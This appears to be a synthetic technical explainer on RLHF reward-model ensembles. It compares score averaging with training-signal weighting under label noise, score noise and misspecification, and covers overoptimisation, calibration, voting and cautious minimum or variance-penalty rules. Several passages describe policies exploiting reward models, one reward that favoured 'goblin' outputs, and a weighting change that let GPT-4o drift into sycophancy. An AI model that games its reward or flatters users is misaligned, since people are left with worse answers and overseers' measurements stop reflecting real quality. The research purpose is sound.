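# Averaging reward models or weighting them by training signals: which copes better with noisy rewards

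## Noisy rewards and the two kinds of ensemble

A reward model is a model trained to score responses in place of human judges while developers train a language model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses people would like better. Developers use one because training needs ratings for far more responses than people could read. The language model being trained is called the policy, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

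Reward models make mistakes, and a policy trained against them learns those mistakes along with the preferences. Some researchers therefore replace the single reward model with an ensemble of several. The simplest ensemble averages its members' scores. Another family of methods uses a quantity from training, such as a loss, to decide which reward model or human label to trust. How well either approach works depends on what is wrong with the reward, and "noisy reward" can refer to at least three different faults.

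### From preference pairs to scores

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y_w$ and $y_l$, with a label that marks $y_w$ as the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual recipe. The reward model often starts as a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, then ties scores to choices:

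$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model gives 1.5 to the preferred response and 0.5 to the other. The gap is 1, the predicted probability of the human choice is about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator clicks the wrong button and reverses the label, the gap becomes −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap also grows, from 0.27 to 0.73. A wrong label on a pair that the model already ranks correctly therefore affects training more than a right label would, but its high loss also makes it easier to detect, and several methods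 search for wrong labels this way.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to both doesn't change the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score on the same prompt.

### What happens to the scores

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest use of a reward model. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged but shifts the distribution of responses. Researchers measure the shift by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-n sampling it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, so sixteen samples give 1.8 nats. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) used up to 12,500 samples, the most that its compute allowed. That setting gives only 8.4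 nats and took roughly 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy itself. It is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes many small updates, each of which raises the probability of responses with high reward. A reward model is most accurate on responses like those it learned from, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point:

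$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty subtracts 0.3 from the reward of a response that has become twenty times as likely as it was under the frozen copy. It is called a KL penalty because the log ratio, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence.

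Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a reinforcement-learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels inside the Bradley-Terry formula and leaves a loss on the policy. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. The loss is then

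$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

The policy thus serves as its own implicit reward model. The update gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks against their label, so mislabelled pairs have a large influence here too.

Original DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, while iterative DPO uses a separate reward model to label new ones. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to choose among several reward models, uses the iterative form. In each iteration, the current policy writes 30 responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The procedure then draws ten pairs per prompt and labels the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, with the previous iteration's policy as the reference, and the updated policy writes the next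 batch. Because DPO sees only which response in a pair scored higher, an error in the scores affects training only if it is large enough to reverse their order and so mislabel the pair.

### Three faults under one name

Label noise means wrong labels in the preference pairs used to train a reward model. It enters during annotation, before the reward model exists. *Anthropic-HH*, also known as HH-RLHF, is a public collection of human choices between chatbot responses. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) gives examples from it in which the annotator chose a verbose or misleading answer over a factually accurate one.

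Estimates of label noise in real data cluster around a fifth to a quarter. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model trained on all the human labels still contradicted 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a summarisation dataset. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of 8,000 labels in UltraFeedback, another widely used preference dataset. These figures measure disagreement rather than error, because people honestly differ and reward models are fallible. There is some evidence that many of the contested labels were wrong. In *RLTHF*, flipping them before training policies by DPO raised the win rate against the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, though only from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR.

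Randomly flipped labels shrink a reward model's margins well before they reverse its rankings. If everyone agrees on a type of pair but a quarter of its labels are wrong, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a reward gap of $\log(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$. The order is still right, but the margin is modest, whereas clean labels would have kept pushing the gap wider. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found the same pattern in trained models after swapping between 0 and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF. One of its reward models kept its accuracy above 61% with up to 30% of labels swapped, but swapping 16% halved its average margin between chosen and rejected responses. At 10%, accuracy had dropped by only 0.9 points, a change that few quality checks would catch.

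Score noise is random error in the scores that a finished reward model gives. It enters later, when the reward model scores the policy's responses. A finished network normally returns the same score each time it reads the same text, so "random" here means that the error varies from one response to the next without any pattern that a policy could learn to exploit. Nguyen and colleagues simulated this noise by adding Gaussian noise to reward-model scores. If two responses deserve scores of 1.0 and 0.5, and each score carries independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the worse response scores higher about 24% of the time. In iterative DPO, nearly a quarter of such pairs would have the wrong winner, even if every human label used to train the reward model had been correct.

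Misspecification is a systematic error in which the reward model rewards the wrong thing. It arises when developers decide what a reward should measure, or when the training data allow a shortcut, and it carries into every later stage. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents one case. The company had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward meant to encourage playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs on the same problem. The policy then mentioned goblins more often, even in conversations without the Nerdy instruction. Scoring each response more precisely would not have helped, because the reward was measuring the wrong thing.

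These faults overlap. Annotators who share a weakness for flattery make errors in the same direction, and a reward model cannot distinguish these errors from a real preference. The influence-function study found sycophantic responses preferred to more objective ones in the same human data. Even purely random labels can lead to systematic error. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that a reward model trained only on noise ranked responses by length.

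### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

All these errors matter more as optimisation goes on, because optimising a policy for high scores also pushes it towards outputs whose scores are too high. Past some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. This is overoptimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

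Observing overoptimisation directly would take a large supply of fresh human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense with a design that later work on ensembles adopted. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human preference. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

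The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. For best-of-n sampling, the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is lost. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and so declined later. A KL penalty helped no more than stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

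Their analysis also separates random from systematic error. Let the proxy score be the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Among responses with proxy score $s$, the expected gold score is

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 is worth 1 on average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but choosing higher-scoring responses still improves quality on average. Noise like this can therefore waste optimisation without making it harmful. The downturn in the gold curves must have another cause, either noise with a different distribution or a systematic error. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, a proxy may keep rewarding length well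 after it stops helping.

The design's inventors acknowledge that a gold reward model is itself a learned scorer, so the experiment cannot measure any gap between the labels and what people actually want. The design also began with clean labels; Coste and colleagues later flipped 25% of them to come closer to human data. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score.

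### Fixed weights and training signals

An ensemble of $k$ reward models usually combines its scores as a weighted sum,

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(x,y)$$

A score-averaged ensemble gives each of its $k$ reward models a fixed weight of $1/k$. A training-signal ensemble uses a quantity observed during training to adjust the weights or to pick a single reward model for the current batch, which amounts to setting one weight to 1 and the others to 0. It can also use that quantity before there are scores to combine, to remove or correct suspect preference pairs so that the reward models learn from cleaner data.

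Weights also matter in deployed systems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals and that their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour. An update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting flattery. Those signals were meant to measure different things, while the members of many research ensembles are nearly identical, but a badly chosen weight does the same kind of damage in both.

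The word "offline" has caused some confusion about score averaging. The first version of the *LASeR* paper, from October 2024, called its equal-weight baseline an "Offline RM Ensemble", and later versions renamed it "RM Score Ensemble". In reinforcement learning, "offline" normally means learning from a fixed dataset collected beforehand. Original DPO does this, but in the *LASeR* baseline the policy generates new responses at every iteration and all the reward models score them. The baseline's weights stay fixed, unlike those of the paper's "Online RM Ensemble", which change after each training batch. A method can be adaptive and still be offline in the usual sense, since LASeR itself can also run once to create a dataset for later training.

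Some training signals come from reward-model training, such as the loss on a single preference pair or the number of ensemble members that rank the pair against its label. These signals measure how well one label fits the pattern in the other labels. They are available before policy training begins, so they can be used to reduce the effect of label noise before it affects the policy.

Other signals come from policy training. *PLC-DPO*, which uses no ensemble, estimates during DPO how likely each label is to be wrong. With 20% of labels deliberately flipped, its average estimate was 0.47 for the flipped pairs and 0.20 for the untouched ones. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen untouched pair about 73% of the time, which is useful, but the two groups still overlap a lot. The method applied only 1.9% of its total correction in the first fifth of training.

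*LASeR* applies a signal from the policy to whole reward models instead of single labels. A bandit algorithm, a rule that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the result, favours the reward models whose preference pairs leave the policy with a low training loss. A low loss means the policy has learned to tell the preferred responses from the rejected ones, but not that the preferred responses are better. For example, a reward model that always favoured the longer response would supply pairs that are very easy to learn.

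## How averaging scores works and what it cancels

In a score-averaged ensemble, all $k$ reward models score every response the policy generates, and the mean of their scores replaces the single score in best-of-n sampling, PPO or iterative DPO. If the models' scores are on different scales, they have to be calibrated before averaging. The extra work comes from scoring, since with four reward models and 30 responses per prompt, as in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, each prompt needs 120 scores instead of 30.

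Averaging reward models helps if they make different mistakes. If one of four models accidentally overrates a response, averaging in the other three models' more accurate scores shrinks the error. The more strongly the models' errors are correlated, the less of the error cancels.

### The variance of an averaged error

Write each member's score as the true quality of the response plus an error $e_i$. Suppose the errors have mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that the average correlation between two members' errors on the same response is $\rho$. The variance of the mean error then contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances:

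$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{k^2}\big(k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\big) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\rho\right)$$

The right-hand side also equals $\sigma^2\rho + \sigma^2(1-\rho)/k$. Adding members shrinks $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/k$ towards zero but does not change $\sigma^2\rho$, the shared error. If every member overrates long answers, the average overrates them just as much.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect the formula to a classical result in survey sampling. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so a thousand people from ten streets tell a pollster less than a thousand people drawn at random. The same reasoning gives an ensemble an effective size,

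$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

which is the number of independent models whose average would be equally noisy. It can never exceed $1/\rho$.

Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.5, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The gap between one model's two scores includes both errors, so its variance is 2, and the model ranks B first about 36% of the time. Averaging four models with independent errors cuts the variance to 0.5 and the misranking rate to 24%. If the four models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 1.25 and the rate to 33%, which makes the four equivalent to 1.6 independent models. Even a thousand such models would still misrank the pair 31% of the time, no better than two independent ones. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) derives the same ceiling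 for equally good models with Gaussian scores, showing that accuracy approaches 100% as models are added only if their errors are uncorrelated.

Measured effective sizes are small. For a panel of four reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56. They measured the errors against another learned model, and any noise in that model's scores looks like an error that all members share, so the true effective size may be somewhat higher. Language-model judges, which are prompted to grade text, show a similar pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a mean error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, for an effective size of 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

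Averaging can still help. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 test problems in school mathematics, then used reward models to choose among them. Averaging five reward models led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single one, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. The small model solved only about 3% of the problems it attempted, so there was little to gain. In theory, fixed but unequal weights could do better than a plain mean by giving less weight to reward models whose errors are large or highly correlated with the rest. In this test, weights estimated from the errors' covariance gained 0.8 points over the plain mean, with an interval from −1.7 to 4.2.

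### Where the members come from

Because the effective size cannot exceed $1/\rho$, how the members are built soon matters more than how many there are. Methods that use fewer resources to build an ensemble make its members share more of their parameters. The table uses the notation of *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), where $M$ is the number of parameters in the large network, $L$ the number in its output layer and $A$ the number in a small adapter.

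| Members | Parameters in memory | Network passes per response | What differs between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models with different seeds | $k(M+L)$ | $k$ | Initial values of the output layer, order of the training data |
| Output heads on one network | $M+kL$ | 1 | The output layer |
| LoRA adapters on one network | $M+kL+kA$ | $k$ | The output layer and small changes inside the network |
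| Unrelated published models | Sum of all the models | $k$ | Training data, architecture and method |

The simplest method is to train one model several times with different random seeds. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, reports that some researchers also give each member its own random resample of the preference pairs. The compute required rises in proportion to the number of members, $k$. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) measured the time required for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. A single model took one hour to train and 382 milliseconds to score a batch of 32 responses, while four members took about four hours and 1,544 milliseconds.

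Memory becomes the obstacle with larger models. Three separate models of 7 billion parameters take up about 42 GB at two bytes per parameter, and PPO also needs memory for the policy, its frozen copy and the training state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues could use three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models for best-of-n sampling but could not load them all during PPO.

Output heads avoid nearly all of this extra compute and memory. The members share one network, and each adds only its own final layer of a few thousand parameters. One pass through the network yields every score. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter network with three separate models of that size. Policies trained against either ensemble reached similar gold scores. The heads also needed only one pass over the training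 data, while each separate model got three. But Ahmed and colleagues used the lowest of the three scores instead of the mean, so their result supports averaged heads only indirectly.

Heads may become near-copies of one another because they use the same features and are trained with the same loss. *RewardUQ* tests a version in which each head is a separate small network, with a penalty for moving far from its random starting values. The penalty should preserve some of the initial differences between heads, but it cannot correct a mistake in the features they share.

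Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the members differ inside the network as well. It freezes the large network and adds a separate set of small trainable matrices, called an adapter, to its layers for each member. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that adapters alone performed poorly, because the frozen network had never learned to predict rewards. They therefore trained the whole network with several heads on one preference dataset, then froze it and trained each member's adapter and head on another. In best-of-n sampling with up to 200 responses per prompt, the LoRA ensemble did as well as separate models, and both did better than the other methods. After PPO, the policy trained with the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 4.20 for the policy trained with heads. The difference is small given the uncertainties of 0.12 and 0.10 in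 these averages.

Adapters save far more memory than computation. In *LoRA on the Go* (2025), 260 adapters of about 26 MB each took up 6.8 GB, or 22% of the size of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model they were made for. But an adapter changes the features at every layer it touches, so each member needs its own pass through the network. In *Soft Specialists* (2026), the members can run together in one enlarged batch, or in chunks when memory is short.

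Averaging parameters instead of scores also reduces computation. Fu and Xue train one reward model that contains several expert sub-networks, then merge the experts into a single network of ordinary size. Training took about two hours, and scoring a batch took 382 milliseconds, the same as for a single model. They compared policies trained against merged models with a policy trained against the mean score of four models trained with different random seeds. The policy whose merged model used six experts at a time in training won 22.0% of comparisons and lost 17.6%, while the policy whose model used four won 11.8% and lost 17.1%; the rest were ties. Merging thus came close to score averaging in a quarter of the scoring time, though the two aren't equivalent, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters.

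A large pool makes it easier to measure how different such members are. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) built one from 261 models that predict brain activity. Changing the seed, the size of the LoRA matrices or the subset of training data added little diversity, while changing the architecture added more. A well-chosen subset of 15 models came within 0.0018 of the full ensemble's score of about 0.35. These were not reward models, but language-model judges show a similar contrast. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its panel of 21 judge configurations had an effective size of about 2.6 but outperformed every individual judge.

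### Unrelated models and unequal quality

Published reward models need no further training and differ most from one another. Nguyen and colleagues chose four models of 7 billion parameters from RewardBench, a public leaderboard: Zephyr, Qwen, Eurus and OLMo. They measured how consistently pairs of these models ranked the same responses to questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, Qwen and Zephyr reached 0.77, Qwen and Eurus 0.58, and Qwen and OLMo 0.43. OLMo also ranked lowest of the four in reasoning on the leaderboard, so some of its disagreement probably came from inaccuracy.

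The formula for effective size doesn't account for this problem because it assumes that all members are equally good. If two models have independent errors with variances 1 and $v$, their average has variance $(1+v)/4$. When $v$ is greater than 3, the average is noisier than the better model alone. Diversity and quality therefore have to be judged together, as the brain-encoding study also found. Across random sets of 20 models, error correlation alone explained 5% of the differences in ensemble performance and average member quality alone explained 23%, but together they explained 97%.

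*CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to combine unrelated reward models, found that averaging their scores did worse than using the best model alone. On human choices from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, three reward models picked the preferred response 60.43%, 54.59% and 48.62% of the time. The average of their scores, put on a common scale, picked it 56.49% of the time, which was better than the typical model but almost four points below the best. On a second collection of human preferences, the best model was right 60.24% of the time and the average 58.93%. A developer who knows which model is best for the task may do better to use it alone, but finding out usually requires labelled examples from that task.

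### Putting scores on one scale

An average also goes wrong if the reward models score on different scales. Suppose three models score A above B by 0.2, while a fourth, whose scores spread more widely, scores B above A by 1.0. The mean gap is $(0.2+0.2+0.2-1.0)/4 = -0.1$, so B gets the higher average even though three of the four models score A higher.

Copies of one model that differ only in their seed should have similar score scales, because the Bradley-Terry loss ties each score gap to the odds of a human choice. Unrelated models may have different scales. Nguyen and colleagues use four models whose scores are log-likelihoods, and they note that averaging is sensitive to differences in the scores' absolute size. *Two is better than one* (2026) studies training with two automatic reward signals. One lay between 0 and 1, while the other, a measure of the model's own confidence, had a much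 wider range. When the raw signals were added together, the confidence signal's effect on the parameters was about ten times as large as the other's, and accuracy fell.

The usual remedy is to standardise each member's scores:

$$\tilde R_i(x,y) = \frac{R_i(x,y) - \mu_i}{\tau_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\tau_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that member's scores on a calibration set, which Afrin and Shihab recommend keeping separate from the data used for training, search and evaluation. If the first three models above have a standard deviation of 1 and the fourth has 5, the fourth model's gap shrinks to 0.2 and A wins by 0.1. Only the division can change the order of the responses to a prompt, because subtracting $\mu_i$ shifts all their scores by the same amount.

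Standardising scores removes their original spread, which sometimes carries information. Wrong labels shrink a reward model's margins, so an ensemble member trained on noisier labels will tend to have a narrower range of scores and less influence on a raw average. Dividing by its small standard deviation restores that influence, so a member that produces almost nothing but noise gets the same weight as an accurate one.

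Some reinforcement-learning methods standardise rewards within the group of responses to a single prompt. *GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward separately before adding them up, because adding first can erase differences between responses. Suppose two of four responses pass only test 1, one passes only test 2 and one passes neither. A plain sum gives the three responses that pass a test the same reward. Standardising separately gives 0.73 to the response that passed the rarer test and 0.42 to each of the other two. Whether passing the rarer test should earn more depends on what the tests measure. Scaling within each group also removes information about how much the responses to a prompt varied, and when they are nearly equal it can magnify tiny random differences.

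Replacing scores with their ranks removes the units, but it treats the gap between first and second place as equal to the gap between ninth and tenth. Afrin and Shihab warn that ranks alone do not justify adding scores from different models. Where the raw scores have no consistent spacing, they suggest learning a map from each model's scores to a common target, such as the observed chance that a response is correct. Learning this map requires trustworthy labels.

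### Transforming scores before adding them

Even on a common scale, a very high score from one reward model can make up for a poor score from another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, limit this by passing each score through a curve that flattens at the top:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma\big(R_i(x,y) - R_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

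The reference $R_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a response that counts as good enough for that prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each term is the log-probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so the sum is the log-probability that the response is good on every property, provided the judgements on different properties are independent.

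Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has 45% and 99%. Both have the same total raw Bradley-Terry score. The transformed scores correspond to joint probabilities of 81% and 45%, so the balanced response scores clearly higher.

Subtracting the reference score matters here, unlike in a plain average, because the Bradley-Terry loss fixes only the gaps between scores, while a score's absolute level determines whether it falls on the steep or flat part of the curve. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that neither the curve nor the centring improved training on its own. Centring also requires extra sampling. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt to estimate the reference score.

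In the experiments, the full transformation produced policies that were both helpful and harmless more often than the best weighted sum of raw scores did, with both best-of-n sampling and PPO. The gain was largest after heavy optimisation, when the policy trained on raw scores had begun to exploit its reward models. The flat part of the curve discourages this because raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% adds almost nothing to the reward. This flattening also discards real differences between good responses.

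The independence assumption suits helpfulness and harmlessness better than it suits four copies of one scorer. If each copy gives a response a 90% chance, the formula multiplies them to 66%, even though the four scores largely reflect the same judgement. The transformation also doesn't repair a weak pool. In the Chatbot Arena test by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, an adapted version reached 56.58%, about the same as the standardised mean.

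### Votes and agreement

Majority voting is a simpler way to remove differences in scale. Each member casts one vote per preference pair, for the response it scores higher, and the response with more votes wins. In the example where one model's scores have a wide range, A wins three votes to one without any calibration.

A vote ignores how far apart the scores are, so two members that score A slightly higher outvote a third that scores B much higher. When the members' scales are comparable, this wastes information. With three independent models in the misranking example, the majority picks the worse response about 30% of the time, compared with 27% for the mean. A vote can also tie if the number of members is even.

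Votes work well for DPO, which needs only a winner for each pair, but they are harder to use with methods that need a score or a full ranking. Suppose three models rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so best-of-n sampling has no overall winner to return.

Agreement selection uses the votes to decide which pairs to train on. In the version Nguyen and colleagues tested as a baseline, the policy writes 32 responses to each prompt and the procedure draws 100 of the 496 possible pairs. The reward models rank each drawn pair, and only the ten pairs with the most agreement go into the preference dataset. This discards pairs on which the models disagree, including close calls that might have taught the policy a finer distinction.

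This filter works well when the models' errors are independent. If four models each misrank a pair 36% of the time, they agree unanimously on about 18% of pairs, and the unanimous choice is wrong only 9% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.5, they agree on about 44% of pairs, but the unanimous choice is wrong 24% of the time because the models more often make the same mistake.

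## Averages, minimums and disagreement penalties when labels are wrong

Averaging reward models cancels mistakes that they make independently. But the models in an ensemble often learn from the same preference pairs, so wrong labels can cause mistakes they share. Some researchers have replaced the mean with more cautious rules, which lower a response's reward when the models disagree about it.

### What wrong labels do to one reward model

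In the label-swapping experiment of *Aligning to Illusions*, score margins shrank long before accuracy fell much. DeBERTa, a reward model with 86 million parameters, lost half its margin when about 16% of labels were swapped, while Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion, lost half at about 33%. The two models also differ in architecture, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. On 8,552 test pairs with unswapped labels, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 2.5 points at 20% swaps, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where the training labels no longer carry any information.

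The share of test pairs that DeBERTa ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% without swaps to almost zero at 50% swaps. The share it ranked incorrectly with high confidence did not grow, so the model became less confident overall.

Which labels are wrong matters as much as how many. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins made DeBERTa reverse 40% of its original rankings, close to the 44% it reversed when half of all labels were swapped at random. Swapping the 30% with the widest margins made it reverse only 23%. Real errors probably fall mostly on the close pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement and estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF labels are noisy, well above the 25% in *RLTHF*. Experiments that flip labels at random may therefore understate the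 harm.

Training on swapped labels also makes reward models worse at choosing responses. *Aligning to Illusions* ran a best-of-n test with 200 prompts and up to 64 responses each, using the reward model trained without swaps as the judge. Choosing with a model trained without swaps raised the judge's score by 0.335, while choosing with a model trained on 50% swaps was no better than picking at random. Every model's own scores still rose as $n$ grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress.

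*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports a similar test on four preference datasets with models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. It describes accuracy as largely unaffected until 30 to 40% of labels are flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept 79 to 95% of their peak accuracy. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already scores 50%. For example, a model that falls from 70% accuracy to 55% keeps 79% of its accuracy but loses three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

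Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5 as they flipped more labels. This improved calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. On UltraFeedback, the average calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped, probably because the original model was overconfident. When 30% of labels are wrong, the Bradley-Terry loss discourages any probability above 0.7, which brings the predictions closer to the accuracy such models reach. A better-calibrated model can still be worse at telling good responses from bad ones.

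Accuracy fell more in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026). Its reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench after training on clean labels, 75.7% when half the labels were random, and 53.2% when all were random. A random label is right about half the time, so the middle case resembles a dataset with a quarter of its labels wrong, which is the noise level Coste and colleagues used to test ensembles.

### Two cautious rules

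Coste and colleagues compared the mean with two other ways to combine the scores of $k$ reward models. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R_{\text{min}}(x,y) = \min_i R_i(x,y), \qquad R_{\text{pen}}(x,y) = \bar R(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i(x,y) - \bar R(x,y)\big)^2$$

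Here $\bar R$ is the mean score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on the variance.

Suppose five reward models give response A the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0. The mean is 2.4 and the minimum is 0. The variance is 1.44, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalised score is $2.4 - 0.72 = 1.68$. Response B gets 2 from every model, so it scores 2 under all three rules. Ranking by the mean therefore selects A, while ranking by the minimum or the penalised score selects B. B is the better choice if A exploits a weakness that four of the models share, but A is better if the fifth model's score is a mistake.

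In this example, the first response wins again if the penalty strength $\lambda$ is below about 0.28. A suitable $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

Unlike the mean, both cautious rules also need scores with a common zero point. If one member scores everything 5 points lower than the others, it will nearly always supply the minimum, and the ensemble will behave like that one model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) deals with this problem when applying the minimum to DPO. It treats several DPO policies as implicit reward models, centres each one's rewards for a given prompt, and then takes the lowest.

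Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

$$R_\beta(x,y) = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-R_i(x,y)/\beta}\right)$$

The formula gives the reward that remains after an imagined adversary shifts weight towards the low scores, with a penalty for shifting set by $\beta$. When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty prevents any shift and the result is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, the result is the mean minus a variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

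Five scores rarely look like a normal distribution, so a strong penalty can lower the result too much. For the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0 with $\beta = 0.1$, the full formula gives 0.16, while the matching penalty with $\lambda = 5$ gives −4.8, far below the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score and its finer terms are hard to estimate. Even the variance has a relative error of about 71% when estimated from five members.

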